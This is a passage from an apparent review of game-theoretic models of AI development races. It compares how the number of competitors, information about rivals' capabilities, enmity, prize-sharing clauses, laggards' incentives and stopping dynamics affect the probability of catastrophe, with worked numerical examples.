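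*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) calls it extreme to assume that only the winner creates risk, because the losers' AI systems could also do serious harm. It also gives the example of biological weapons programmes, which can release pathogens that spread far beyond the countries involved. A laboratory that is losing an arms race can have such an accident just as easily as one that is winning, so independent risk is the natural rule.

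In their own model of two competitors, the chance of disaster depends on a weighted sum of the winner's and the loser's investments in safety. They find that, for plausible values of the loser's weight, the race becomes more dangerous as that weight grows. One reason is that the loser is likely to be the less capable competitor, who invests less in safety. The other is free riding, since each competitor can rely partly on the other's investment.

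The free-riding effect can be small on its own. With two equal players, α = 1 and π = 0.1, giving all the weight to the loser instead of the winner raises the risk only from 4.3 to 4.8 percent in the contest used here. Because the players are equally capable, this comparison leaves out corner-cutting by laggards. The model in which laggards cut corners also uses a different success function, based on the difference between performances. Still, the comparison suggests that any large effect would have to come from inequality between competitors or a larger prize.

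Often nobody knows which rule applies. Developers of similar AI systems may share a hidden flaw, so that all the systems are dangerous or none is, but each developer can also make its own mistakes. Suppose players assign probability λ to a shared threshold and 1 − λ to independent risks. Their choices don't depend on λ, because both rules lead to the same formula. At α = 1 and π = 0.1, with no safe strength, ten competitors are safer than two only if λ exceeds 73 percent, and three are safer than two only if it exceeds 88 percent. Using Polborn's result to defend having many competitors therefore requires considerable confidence that the danger comes from the technology itself rather than from individual developers' mistakes.

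### Speed against safety with limited resources

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calls the model a static race because firms choose this split only once and cannot react to each other's progress.

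The paper's main result on market structure is that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms raises both total speed and the probability of catastrophe given that AGI arrives. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter.

In the winner's-risk contest, this happens because a firm with many rivals wins less often, so it has less reason to worry about its own product's safety, and extra speed improves its chances more. Since the pool is fixed, whatever the firms add to speed comes out of safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the idea that competition leads firms to neglect safety is familiar. The fragmentation result is more specific because it holds even though the industry's total money and computing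 power have not grown.

### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet they keep racing. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

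The winner's-risk figures show how this can happen. Each developer expects 0.004 from a race between two, but −0.026 from a race among three, so all three would be better off if nobody built the technology. But a developer that quits while its two rivals carry on at the same risk gets −0.057. Even if those two then slow down to the level of a two-player contest, it gets −0.043. Quitting is worse than racing because the developer still faces the danger its rivals create and gives up its chance of the prize.

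Winning has a positive expected payoff in these examples, but the payoff can turn negative in a more decisive contest. At α = 1.5, a developer certain to win would expect a payoff of 0.008 in a field of three, but −0.002 in a field of four. It would still rather win than lose, because a rival's victory would bring the same danger without the prize.

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) starts from a similar puzzle about states. Standard theory predicts that investors wait when the outcome is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI while acknowledging that it could fail catastrophically. Tan models the race as a preemption game, in which each side tries to act before the other. In the model, the loss from failure can far exceed the money invested, because failure can ruin the whole system, and the size of that loss is tied to the speed of development.

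### When extra resources make firms safer

In the model of speed and safety, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the probability of catastrophe given arrival changes sign at the critical market size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, more resources may improve safety in markets with few firms because developers can spend more on safety as well as capability.

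Why should the sign change at the same point where the expected payoff turns negative? A small extension of the winner's-risk contest has this property, although the mechanism in the paper may be different. Let r_i be the share of its resources R that firm i devotes to speed. The firm reaches AGI at the rate R·r_i per year, and the probability of catastrophe if it arrives first is again r_i. Firms discount the future at a rate ρ. Firm i's average payoff becomes

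R·[r_i(1 − r_i)π − (r_1² + … + r_N²)] / [ρ + R(r_1 + … + r_N)].

In this extension, greater speed improves a firm's chance of being first and also brings the arrival date forward. A firm welcomes an earlier arrival only if it expects to gain from it. The boundary between expected gain and expected loss is N = 2 + π, which falls between two and three firms when π = 0.1.

With two firms, the expected payoff is positive, and impatience gives each firm an extra reason to hurry. Plentiful resources weaken that reason because AGI arrives soon anyway, and the risk falls from 4.5 percent when resources are very scarce to 4.3 percent when they are plentiful. With three firms, the expected payoff is negative, so each firm gains from delay. Plentiful resources limit how long they can delay, and the risk rises from 4.5 to 5.7 percent.

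A limit on computing power would therefore reduce the risk in a race among three firms but increase it in a race between two. That increase is tiny in this example, and it concerns only the risk once AGI arrives. Slower development also postpones any disaster, which has some value even if the eventual risk is a little higher.

### Consolidation, commitment and a public competitor

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, resource regulation, commitment devices and the entry of a cautious public developer can each improve welfare in some environments. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capability.

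How much consolidation helps depends on how far it goes. In the winner's-risk column, merging ten developers into five lowers the danger only from 7.6 to 6.8 percent, while merging five into two lowers it to 4.3 percent. With a shared threshold, merging ten into five would raise the danger from 0.9 to 1.5 percent. A competition authority would therefore need a view about the source of the danger to judge whether a merger improved safety.

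The Harris School of Public Policy explains that if one company convincingly commits to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. The same happens in the winner's-risk contest with two developers. If one commits to a risk of 2 percent, the other's best reply is 3.1 percent instead of 4.3, and the overall risk falls to 2.7 percent. The committed developer wins only 39 percent of the time, but its payoff rises from 0.004 to 0.012. Its rival slows down because losing to a careful opponent is less dangerous, which makes winning less urgent.

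The rival gains even more, with a payoff of 0.032, so each developer would prefer the other to slow down first. A promise would not be enough either, because a developer whose rival has slowed to 3.1 percent would want to return to 3.7 percent.

Committing to lower risk has much less effect when every technology can fail separately. If one of two developers commits to cutting its risk from 2.3 to 1.2 percent, the other reduces its own only to 2.1 percent, and the committed developer's payoff barely changes. The commitment makes the rival safer whether the rival wins or loses, so it does not make losing any less bad compared with winning.

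If unilateral commitment is hard, firms may want the government to impose the same limit on every competitor. Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies' calls for industry-wide rules need not be purely public-spirited, since common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. That fits the contests here, in which equal restraint leaves everyone's odds of winning unchanged. But a company might also call for rules because they would burden its rivals more, and the model does not help distinguish these motives.

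The finding on public entry is that a government project that puts safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach, according to the Harris School of Public Policy.

Only part of this holds in the winner's-risk contest. If a public developer with a fixed risk of 2 percent joins a race between two private ones, the private developers raise their risk from 4.3 to 4.7 percent because they have another rival to beat. The overall risk still falls, but only to 4.2 percent, because the public developer wins less than a fifth of the time. If its fixed risk were 3 percent, adding it would make the race more dangerous.

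A well-funded public project does better. If it can win about half the time at a risk of 1 percent, the overall risk falls to 2.8 percent, even though the private developers' risk rises to 4.8 percent. The benefit in this case comes from the public project winning in place of a riskier competitor, so a government would gain little by funding a careful project but leaving it far behind the leaders.

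## Theory: unequal competitors and what they know about each other

The contests so far have had equally able competitors, but real competitors differ in ability and often don't know who is ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a winner's-risk model of an AI race with both features. They concluded that the race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities, though later work supports this only for some races.

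### Skill against caution

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins every team.

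The maximum μ measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score, while the most capable team possible beats the least capable by μ points if both are equally careful. Skill therefore usually decides the race when μ is 5, while recklessness usually decides it when μ is 0.1.

A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if disaster strikes and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is enmity, or how much a team dislikes a rival's safe victory. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Compared with losing safely, winning safely is better by e and a disaster is worse by 1 − e, so the prize ratio π is e/(1 − e). The ratio of 0.1 used in earlier examples means an enmity of only 0.09.

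Armstrong and colleagues plot their results for enmities of 1 and 0.5. Even an enmity of 0.5 gives a prize ratio of 1, ten times the ratio in the earlier examples. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race between two countries, includes a separate public loss from catastrophe, which can exceed the value of a safe win. Without that loss, a disaster would count as no worse than submission to a rival.

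### Three states of knowledge

In an example with five teams, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, the teams' capabilities turn out to be 1.7, 1.5, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.3. How safe the winner is depends on what the teams know when they choose.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, all choose the same safety. Cutting s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of an equally safe rival is worth e·s. The extra danger matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Gain and cost are equal at

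s = μ/(en),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Here s is 0.8. The team with capability 1.7 wins, and the risk of disaster is 20 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. A strong team will probably win anyway, so extra risk costs it more and gains it less. A weak team can win only against other weak teams, and it cuts its precautions to beat them. In the example, the best team chooses 1.7/3, or 0.57, and the risk is 43 percent.

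When everybody knows all the capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. The best team wins with a safety of

s = Δ/e,

or 1 if the gap is at least e. This is as careful as it can be without tempting the second team to overtake it. With a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses 0.4. To win, the second team would have to go below 0.2, which would bring it a payoff of at most 0.2. It gets the same by letting the leader win, since half of 0.4 is also 0.2. The risk is 60 percent, three times as high as when nobody knew anything.

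Averaged over all possible capabilities, the probability of disaster is 20 percent with no information, 44 percent with private information and 45 percent with public information. In this model, having no information is always at least as safe as having either kind. Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case came close to describing AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build.

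### Two teams and five

The table gives disaster probabilities at an enmity of 0.5, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Weight of skill (μ) | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 5 | 60.0% | 72.2% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 5 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
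| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 21.9% |

Every kind of race is safer when skill counts for more, because recklessness then gives less of an advantage. Armstrong and colleagues see little chance of changing how much skill counts, since that depends on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks helps little.

Adding teams usually increases the danger. With no information, this happens for the same reason as in the symmetric winner's-risk formula. With public information, it happens because a larger field tends to have a smaller gap between the top two teams. At μ = 2, the average gap is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

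Private information is the exception, because adding teams can then lower the risk. At μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3.0 to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks in this case and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two. At an enmity of 0.5, however, five teams are safer than two only when μ exceeds about 3.8, by which point the risk has fallen to about 5 percent. The exception therefore gives little support for adding teams to a dangerous race when enmity is strong.

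The exception is wider when enmity is low. Armstrong and colleagues write that more teams certainly increase the risk when skill counts for little, but this doesn't follow from their formula when enmity is below one seventh. At μ = 1 and a prize ratio of 0.1, the risk is 38.9 percent with two teams, 36.5 with three, 37.1 with four and 38.9 again with five.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Splitting teams would help only in special circumstances, and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other's abilities.

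### How enmity changes the value of information

Lower enmity always reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged, but the size of the effect depends on what the teams know. For two teams at μ = 2, the results are these:

| Enmity | Prize ratio (π) | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 9.9% | 4.5% |
| just above 0 | just above 0 | 8.3% | 0% |

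With private information, the risk is still 8.3 percent when enmity is close to zero, meaning that the teams hardly care who wins. The highest score wins for certain, so a weak team can beat an equally weak one by being slightly less careful. When enmity is tiny, a team gains little by doing this, but it also gives up little safety, so the undercutting continues until the weakest possible team takes no precautions. If enmity is exactly zero, teams have no reason to undercut each other and can all choose full safety. This abrupt change probably results more from the rule for picking the winner than from anything in real races.

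The summary of the paper presents extra information as a danger in general, although the text acknowledges that public information can be safer than private when enmity and the weight of skill are low. For two teams and μ of at least 1 + e, the formulas make public information the riskier of the two only if

μ > [(1 + e)² + e²]/(3e).

At an enmity of 0.5, this means a μ above 1.7. At a prize ratio of 0.1, it means a μ above 4.4, where the risk is only about 2 percent. So for teams that fear disaster much more than defeat, learning about their rivals as well as themselves makes the race safer, except where it is already fairly safe.

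Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. They note that secrecy about capabilities can hinder trust. Keeping teams ignorant of each other might therefore raise enmity, and so increase the risk that secrecy was meant to reduce.

### Sharing the prize

Enmity also falls if the winner has to share what it wins. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers commit in advance to donating a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, adds such a clause to the race described above.

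The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. The firms may not value the donation as much as money of their own, so the model has a second kind of enmity, d, for donations. At d = 0 a donated prize is as good as a prize kept, and at d = 1 it is as bad as disaster. The clause multiplies every firm's payoff from a safe outcome by 1 − τd, which has no effect on their choices. It also reduces enmity from e to

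e·(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

The winner and loser both benefit from the donation, so the firms compete only for the rest of the prize. With two firms, μ = 2, e = 0.5 and public information, the risk without a clause is 22.9 percent, and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. If they pledge half the prize to causes with d = 0.2, enmity falls to 0.28, the risk falls to 13.2 percent, and the expected payoff rises to 0.67. If they pledge the whole prize, neither gains by winning, so neither cuts corners, and each firm's expected payoff is 0.80.

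In this example, firms gain from a full pledge as long as d is below 0.42. With five firms, the limit rises to 0.67, because a firm gains more from making the race safe when the race is more dangerous. This limit is higher than the firms' enmity towards one another, so they would agree even to a donation that they like less than a rival's victory.

The clause can also work after the firms have learned who is ahead. In the earlier example with five teams, the leader was ahead by 0.2 and chose a safety of 0.4. If all five pledge 65 percent of the prize to causes with d = 0.2, the leader can take full precautions without losing its place. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.87, and each rival's rises from 0.20 to 0.70.

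Bova, Müller and Harack go further and argue that firms that agreed to a clause early would have no reason to abandon it once they knew each other's capabilities. This claim is too strong under their own payoffs, because a leader whose gap is at least e wins in complete safety without any clause, so a pledge only costs it money. With two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, the leader has such a gap in 56 percent of races. The clause would therefore have to bind a winner that wanted to escape it, and Bova, Müller and Harack warn that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

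Private information is a further difficulty. Under the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, the two firms would still face at least an 8.3 percent risk of catastrophe if they pledged anything less than the whole prize. This minimum follows from the assumption that the highest score always wins.

### When luck helps decide the winner

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop that assumption. Two states have random capabilities and choose their safety as before, but a lead in the score now only improves the odds. If k_1 and k_2 are the scores, state 1 wins with probability

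e^(m·k_1) / (e^(m·k_1) + e^(m·k_2)),

where e on this line is the mathematical constant 2.718. The number m is the decisiveness of the race, though it works on the difference between scores and not on their ratio, as α does. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent. As m grows without limit, luck vanishes and the model becomes the race of Armstrong and colleagues.

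As in the contests of the earlier sections, more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that with no information or private information, the risk always rises with decisiveness (m), unless the risk is zero. With public information, they prove only that the risk is higher when m is very large than when it is close to zero. In their simulations, the risk climbs steeply and then declines slightly once m is above 20.

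States that learn their rival's capability compete less if the gap is wide, but cut their precautions drastically if it is narrow. Luck matters most in the second case. Suppose the enmity is 0.9. If capabilities are equal and there is no luck, both states drop all precautions and disaster is certain. With luck at m = 6, solving the model gives each state a safety of 0.37, so the risk falls to 63 percent. If one state leads by 0.5, the risk is 44 percent without luck and 46 percent at m = 6.

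This is why Emery-Xu and colleagues find public information safer than private information except when decisiveness is high. At an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, private information is riskier below m = 6 and public information is riskier above it. Having no information about capabilities is always at least as safe as private information, which agrees with the earlier model.

The disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues therefore comes mainly from one assumption. They took decisiveness to be unlimited and concentrated on high enmity, a combination that makes public information look bad. Emery-Xu and colleagues reproduce their equations as the limiting case, so the two papers do not conflict about the mathematics. (The later paper's condition for public information to be riskier in that limit has (1 + e)³ where the earlier formulas imply (1 + e)².)

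An enmity of 0.9 is itself extreme, since it corresponds to a prize ratio of 9. In the model, neither state cuts its precautions, whatever it knows, as long as m times the enmity is at most 1. For a state that expects to lose, a small cut in safety raises its small chance of winning by a proportion of at most m times the cut, so the expected gain cannot exceed the expected loss. At a prize ratio of 0.1, both states would choose complete safety until m reached 11, when a lead of 0.1 wins 75 percent of the time. For such states, information affects safety only in highly decisive races.

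States may also differ in how much they fear a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may fear one less than democracies do, and show that a careful state lowers its safety when it faces a less careful one. This is the reverse of the previous section's result on commitment.

Four historical cases illustrate the effects of information. In the late 1950s, the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed that the space race was close and led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme that he had given low priority. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Most states that know they are far behind in nuclear weapons have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These cases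 fit the model and make its mechanism plausible, but they don't test it, because there is only one case for each combination of secrecy and distance, and the evidence is mostly about the speed of a programme rather than its safety.

In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, where nobody knows at first whether the goal is achievable, news of a rival's progress encourages effort but also discourages those who have fallen behind. Competitors may also be unable to see whether a rival has stopped, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

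### When a laggard deploys a dangerous technology

In all these models, a state chooses its safety once. In reality, a competitor that is behind can wait and learn, or use what it has before it understands the dangers. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, studies this choice in a contest between two states.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can deploy the technology or wait. A state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 1 has only the weaker version, which is still new and dangerous for it. At level 3, the technology is safe and certain to succeed. The winner receives 0, the loser −e, and both receive −1 in a disaster.

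A simplified calculation shows when a laggard at level 1 will gamble. Suppose that it is sure to lose if it waits. Deploying now leads to a disaster with probability δ and has a decisive result of some kind, either victory or disaster, with probability h. Otherwise the attempt fails and the state loses anyway. Its expected payoff from trying is −δ − (1 − h)e, compared with −e from waiting, so it tries if

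h·e > δ.

With an 11 percent risk of disaster and a 40 percent chance of a decisive result, a laggard gambles only if its enmity is above 0.275. At a prize ratio of 0.1, it would refuse to gamble even if every attempt were decisive.

In the full model, a laggard that waits may still win, and the leader may also cause a disaster, but the outcome still depends on the product of enmity and effectiveness. Under conditions that Stafford and colleagues specify, nobody takes a risk when this product is very low. When it is in a middle range, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if the laggard catches up. When it is high, the laggard gambles, and the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can then deploy something equally powerful that it understands better.

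Armstrong and colleagues would expect the opposite in that last case, since equal and known capabilities lead to certain disaster in their model. Their teams cannot learn, and the second-best team has no chance of winning once the leader has chosen its level of safety. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard always has some chance of success and can become safer without becoming weaker. Whether a close race is the most dangerous kind thus depends on whether catching up gives a team a better chance of winning by cutting corners or a better understanding of the dangers.

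A laggard that gambles can make the leader reckless too, because the leader may try to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A race among three states is safest with one leader and two laggards when either enmity or the effectiveness of the weaker version is low, and safest with a three-way tie when both are high.

Safety research can backfire in this model. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version while its risk is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can be expected to hold back, and above 20 percent the leader holds back too. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to deploy that version, making a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements below 17 percent reduce the danger. These figures assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium.

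Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that outsiders should help laggards catch up or leaders pull away. In their model, reducing enmity never raises the danger, so it is a more dependable aim. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a bargain could sometimes sustain itself.

### Why followers gamble

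Competitors who are behind have a reason to take risks even in contests with no shared danger. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models two competitors who pay a running cost while they stay in the contest. Each can advance at a steady rate or make a risky move that may carry it further forward or set it back. Success arrives at a random time, and whoever is ahead at that moment takes the prize.

The follower always makes the risky move until it drops out, however poor the move's average return, because it can catch up only if progress varies. If both competitors advanced steadily, the gap between them would never change, and the follower would do better to leave than to stay in a contest it could not win. A larger prize relative to the cost of staying in makes the follower hold on, and keep gambling, at a wider gap.

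The leader plays safe if the risky move has a lower average return than steady progress. If the return is somewhat higher, the leader gambles only when the follower is close to giving up, hoping to make it quit. If the return is much higher, both always gamble.

*To Fight or to Give Up?* models a contest with a deadline, in which effort is high while the players are level but collapses once one takes the lead. Similarly, in Liu's model without the risky move, even a slight lead makes the follower drop out at once. Whether followers give up or become reckless thus depends partly on whether they can gamble.

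However, Liu's follower risks only its own position, and because it was going to lose anyway, a setback does it little harm. A catastrophe that ruins everyone also takes away what the follower would have kept after a safe defeat, which is nearly everything when enmity is low. Liu's result therefore applies to dangerous technologies only when losing is almost as bad as disaster or the gamble is unlikely to cause one. The same caution applies to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which each participant's risk fell only on that participant.

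## Theory: races in which competitors can stop or slow down

In most of the models so far, competitors make one choice and cannot react to each other. A real company can see a rival halt a project and then halt its own. Restraint that would be foolish against a rival with fixed plans may be worthwhile against one that will respond. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how soon the rival notices, how it responds, and how much a firm can gain before the rival reacts.

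### When to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop, which is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While the frontier (the more advanced of the two technologies) moves, disaster can strike at a hazard rate h, which never falls as the frontier advances. Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once the frontier stops, it is safe, as in a shared-threshold model, because the danger lies in crossing an unknown level.

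Suppose that further progress raises a firm's profits at a proportional rate G per year. Going on for a moment adds that proportion to all future profits, but with a hazard rate of h the firm may lose them all. The firm therefore stops when

G ≤ h.

A firm whose profits would grow by 8 percent a year accepts a hazard of 5 percent a year and refuses one of 10 percent.

Competition enters through G, which includes the customers a firm would take from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh derive lower and upper limits on how far the frontier goes in any equilibrium. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced from the start. The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it wrongly believed that the rival would advance no further.

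The distance between the limits depends on how much profit comes from being ahead. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 30 percent a year, and its market share depends on the difference between the two firms' technologies, with decisiveness m = 1. When the firms are level, G is therefore 0.3 + m/2, or 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 40 percent a year. The frontier stops between 1.9 and 3.5 years from the start, by which time the probability of catastrophe is between 44 and 78 percent. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they did, both limits would fall to one year and the probability to 22 percent. In another example, where two firms choose how much to produce and better technology lowers their costs, the probability is between 23 and 25 percent, so rivalry adds very little risk.

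### Why neither firm goes past the upper limit

The argument for the upper limit works backwards. Suppose both firms have reached the limit and one of them stops. By the definition of the limit, the other gains nothing from going further against a rival that has stopped, so it stops too. The first firm can foresee this, so it knows it can end the race by stopping, and beyond the limit both firms prefer ending it to carrying on.

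Before the upper limit, the same foresight discourages restraint. If both firms planned to stop together earlier, each would do better to let the other stop and then continue alone. The firms therefore stop either together at the limit or at different times before it. In the market-share example, they stop together at the limit when m is 1, provided that one firm has the role of stopping first, and at different times once m exceeds about 1.8.

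Fudenberg and Koh prove these results for two firms and note that the argument for the upper limit extends to more than two. A firm that stops knows that the remaining firms will see it stop and then face the same choice. This continues until only one firm is left, and that firm prefers to stop.

The limit itself changes with the number of firms. With n equal firms in the market-share example, G becomes 0.3 + m(n − 1)/n. It rises from 0.8 with two firms to 1.2 with ten, and the probability of catastrophe at the upper limit rises from 78 to 92 percent. This bears on the disagreement between the static models, because the risk rises even though the danger comes from the frontier alone, the assumption that made larger fields safer in Polborn's contest.

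The difference lies in what a firm loses in a disaster. Here it loses only its profits, and a firm with a tenth of the market has few profits to lose. Suppose instead that each firm also values survival itself at 1 a year, while the whole market is worth π a year and does not grow. The rate of gain for level firms is then

G = mπ(n − 1)/(n² + nπ),

which is Polborn's formula with m in place of α. At π = 0.1 and m = 1, two firms stop when the hazard reaches 2.4 percent a year and ten firms when it reaches 0.9 percent. (For more than two firms this rules out only small steps forward, so the earlier warning about large jumps applies.) A shared threshold therefore makes a large field safer only if losing firms still have a lot to lose.

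### When news of a stop arrives late

A firm cannot end the race by stopping if its rival doesn't notice. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the rival learns of the stop after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind and still faces the danger that its rival creates.

In their worked example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of a = 0.5 a year, its rival's progress lowers them at b = 0.25, and the hazard is constant at h = 1, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year. Since h is greater than a, firms that saw each other perfectly would stop at once. With a discount rate of ρ = 0.1, and measured against a firm's current yearly profit, a joint stop is worth 10, racing until disaster is worth 1.18, and stopping alone without ever getting an answer is worth 0.74. (These values break a condition in the paper that ρ exceed a − b, but the payoffs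 are finite without it.)

Racing until disaster is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

(h − a + b)/(ρa),

which is 15 years here. A rival with a delay that long would notice the stop before disaster only 6 percent of the time. Even so small a chance makes stopping worthwhile, because a joint stop is worth over eight times as much as the race. Patience matters a great deal in this result. At a discount rate of 1, the longest tolerable delay is a year and a half.

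With shorter delays, every equilibrium in this example ends in a stop, but each firm would like the other to stop first. Both may therefore continue past the upper limit while they wait for each other. Under conditions that Fudenberg and Koh specify, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay, because a firm that outlasts its rival gains only the extra progress it makes before it learns that the rival has stopped.

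### Three zones of trust

The argument also requires each firm to believe that its rival would respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm may be a reckless type that never stops. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

A firm can show restraint in two ways. It can stop first and hope that the rival follows, or both can stop on a date that each expects. The second way usually requires less trust, but it brings a temptation to keep going until there is proof that the other has stopped. This leads to three zones:

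- With low trust, rational firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- With medium trust, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which they never stop.
- With high trust, a firm would be willing to stop first. Stopping at once is still an equilibrium, and the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most the square of a ratio: the odds of rationality at the edge of the zone, divided by the actual odds.

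In the example with a discount rate of 0.1 and an average delay of two years, the boundaries between the zones are 8.7 and 17.4 percent. Firms would have to be almost sure of facing a reckless rival for doubt alone to make the race inevitable. Less patient firms need much more trust. With a discount rate of 1 and an average delay of one year, the boundaries are 39 and 74 percent.

Actual recklessness is a larger problem than unfounded doubt in the patient case. If each of two firms is rational with probability 90 percent, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one is reckless and will keep racing until disaster strikes. The chance that two rational firms race forever because each doubts the other is at most 0.05 percent.

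Faster news can also do harm. If a firm will soon learn whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for confirmation, so an agreement to stop on a set date may fail. In the patient example at 8.3 percent trust, a joint stop is possible when news takes more than 2.3 years on average. Between 2.3 years and about seven months, racing is the only outcome, and below seven months firms become willing to stop first. In this example, faster news can rule out a joint stop and leave only racing only when trust is between about 7 and 12 percent.

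### When danger outlasts the stop

All of these results assume that a halt ends the danger. A technology may instead remain dangerous for as long as it exists, for example because somebody could misuse it at any time. Fudenberg and Koh show that the stopping rule then becomes

G ≤ h′/(ρ + h),

where h′ is the rate at which the hazard rises as technology advances. A firm already has to live with the present hazard, so only the increase can make it stop. A severe but constant hazard doesn't stop anyone. In the market-share example the hazard grows at 40 percent a year, which keeps the right-hand side below 0.4, while G is 0.8. The firms would never stop.

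Assuming that stops are permanent is also a strong assumption, since a company that halts a programme can usually restart it. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the upper limit no longer holds once firms can resume. Threats to resume could sustain races beyond that limit, but also an earlier stop.

### Pausing until safety catches up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safe level of capability, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster can strike only while the capability frontier is above the safe level, at a hazard rate that may grow with the gap between them. If the firms pause above the safe level, the danger continues until the safe level catches up.

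The paper compares two strategies, racing and pacing. Under racing, a firm always goes at full speed. Under pacing, firms tied at the safe level advance with it. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and a leader above the safe level either pauses at once or races on for a while first. Both strategies depend only on the current positions.

A constant hazard h above the safe level makes the comparison simple. As before, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate a and its rival's lowers them at rate b, with a greater than b. Starting level on the safe level, and measured against current yearly profit, each firm gets

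1/[ρ − g(a − b)] if both pace, and 1/[ρ + h − (a − b)] if both race.

Both firms prefer pacing if h exceeds (1 − g)(a − b), the extra profit growth from racing together. If h is lower, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium, because either firm can secure at least the racing payoff whatever the other does.

A second boundary lies at (1 − g)a. Consider a firm that is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows to the safe pace, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up but gives up (1 − g)a of its own growth. If h is above that amount, the leader does better by slowing down even though the rival never will, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two boundaries, pacing and racing are both equilibria.

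When a = 0.2, b = 0.1, g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.15, the boundaries are 5 and 10 percent a year. The table gives results calculated from the paper's formulas for these values. The last column concerns hidden progress, which the next part explains.

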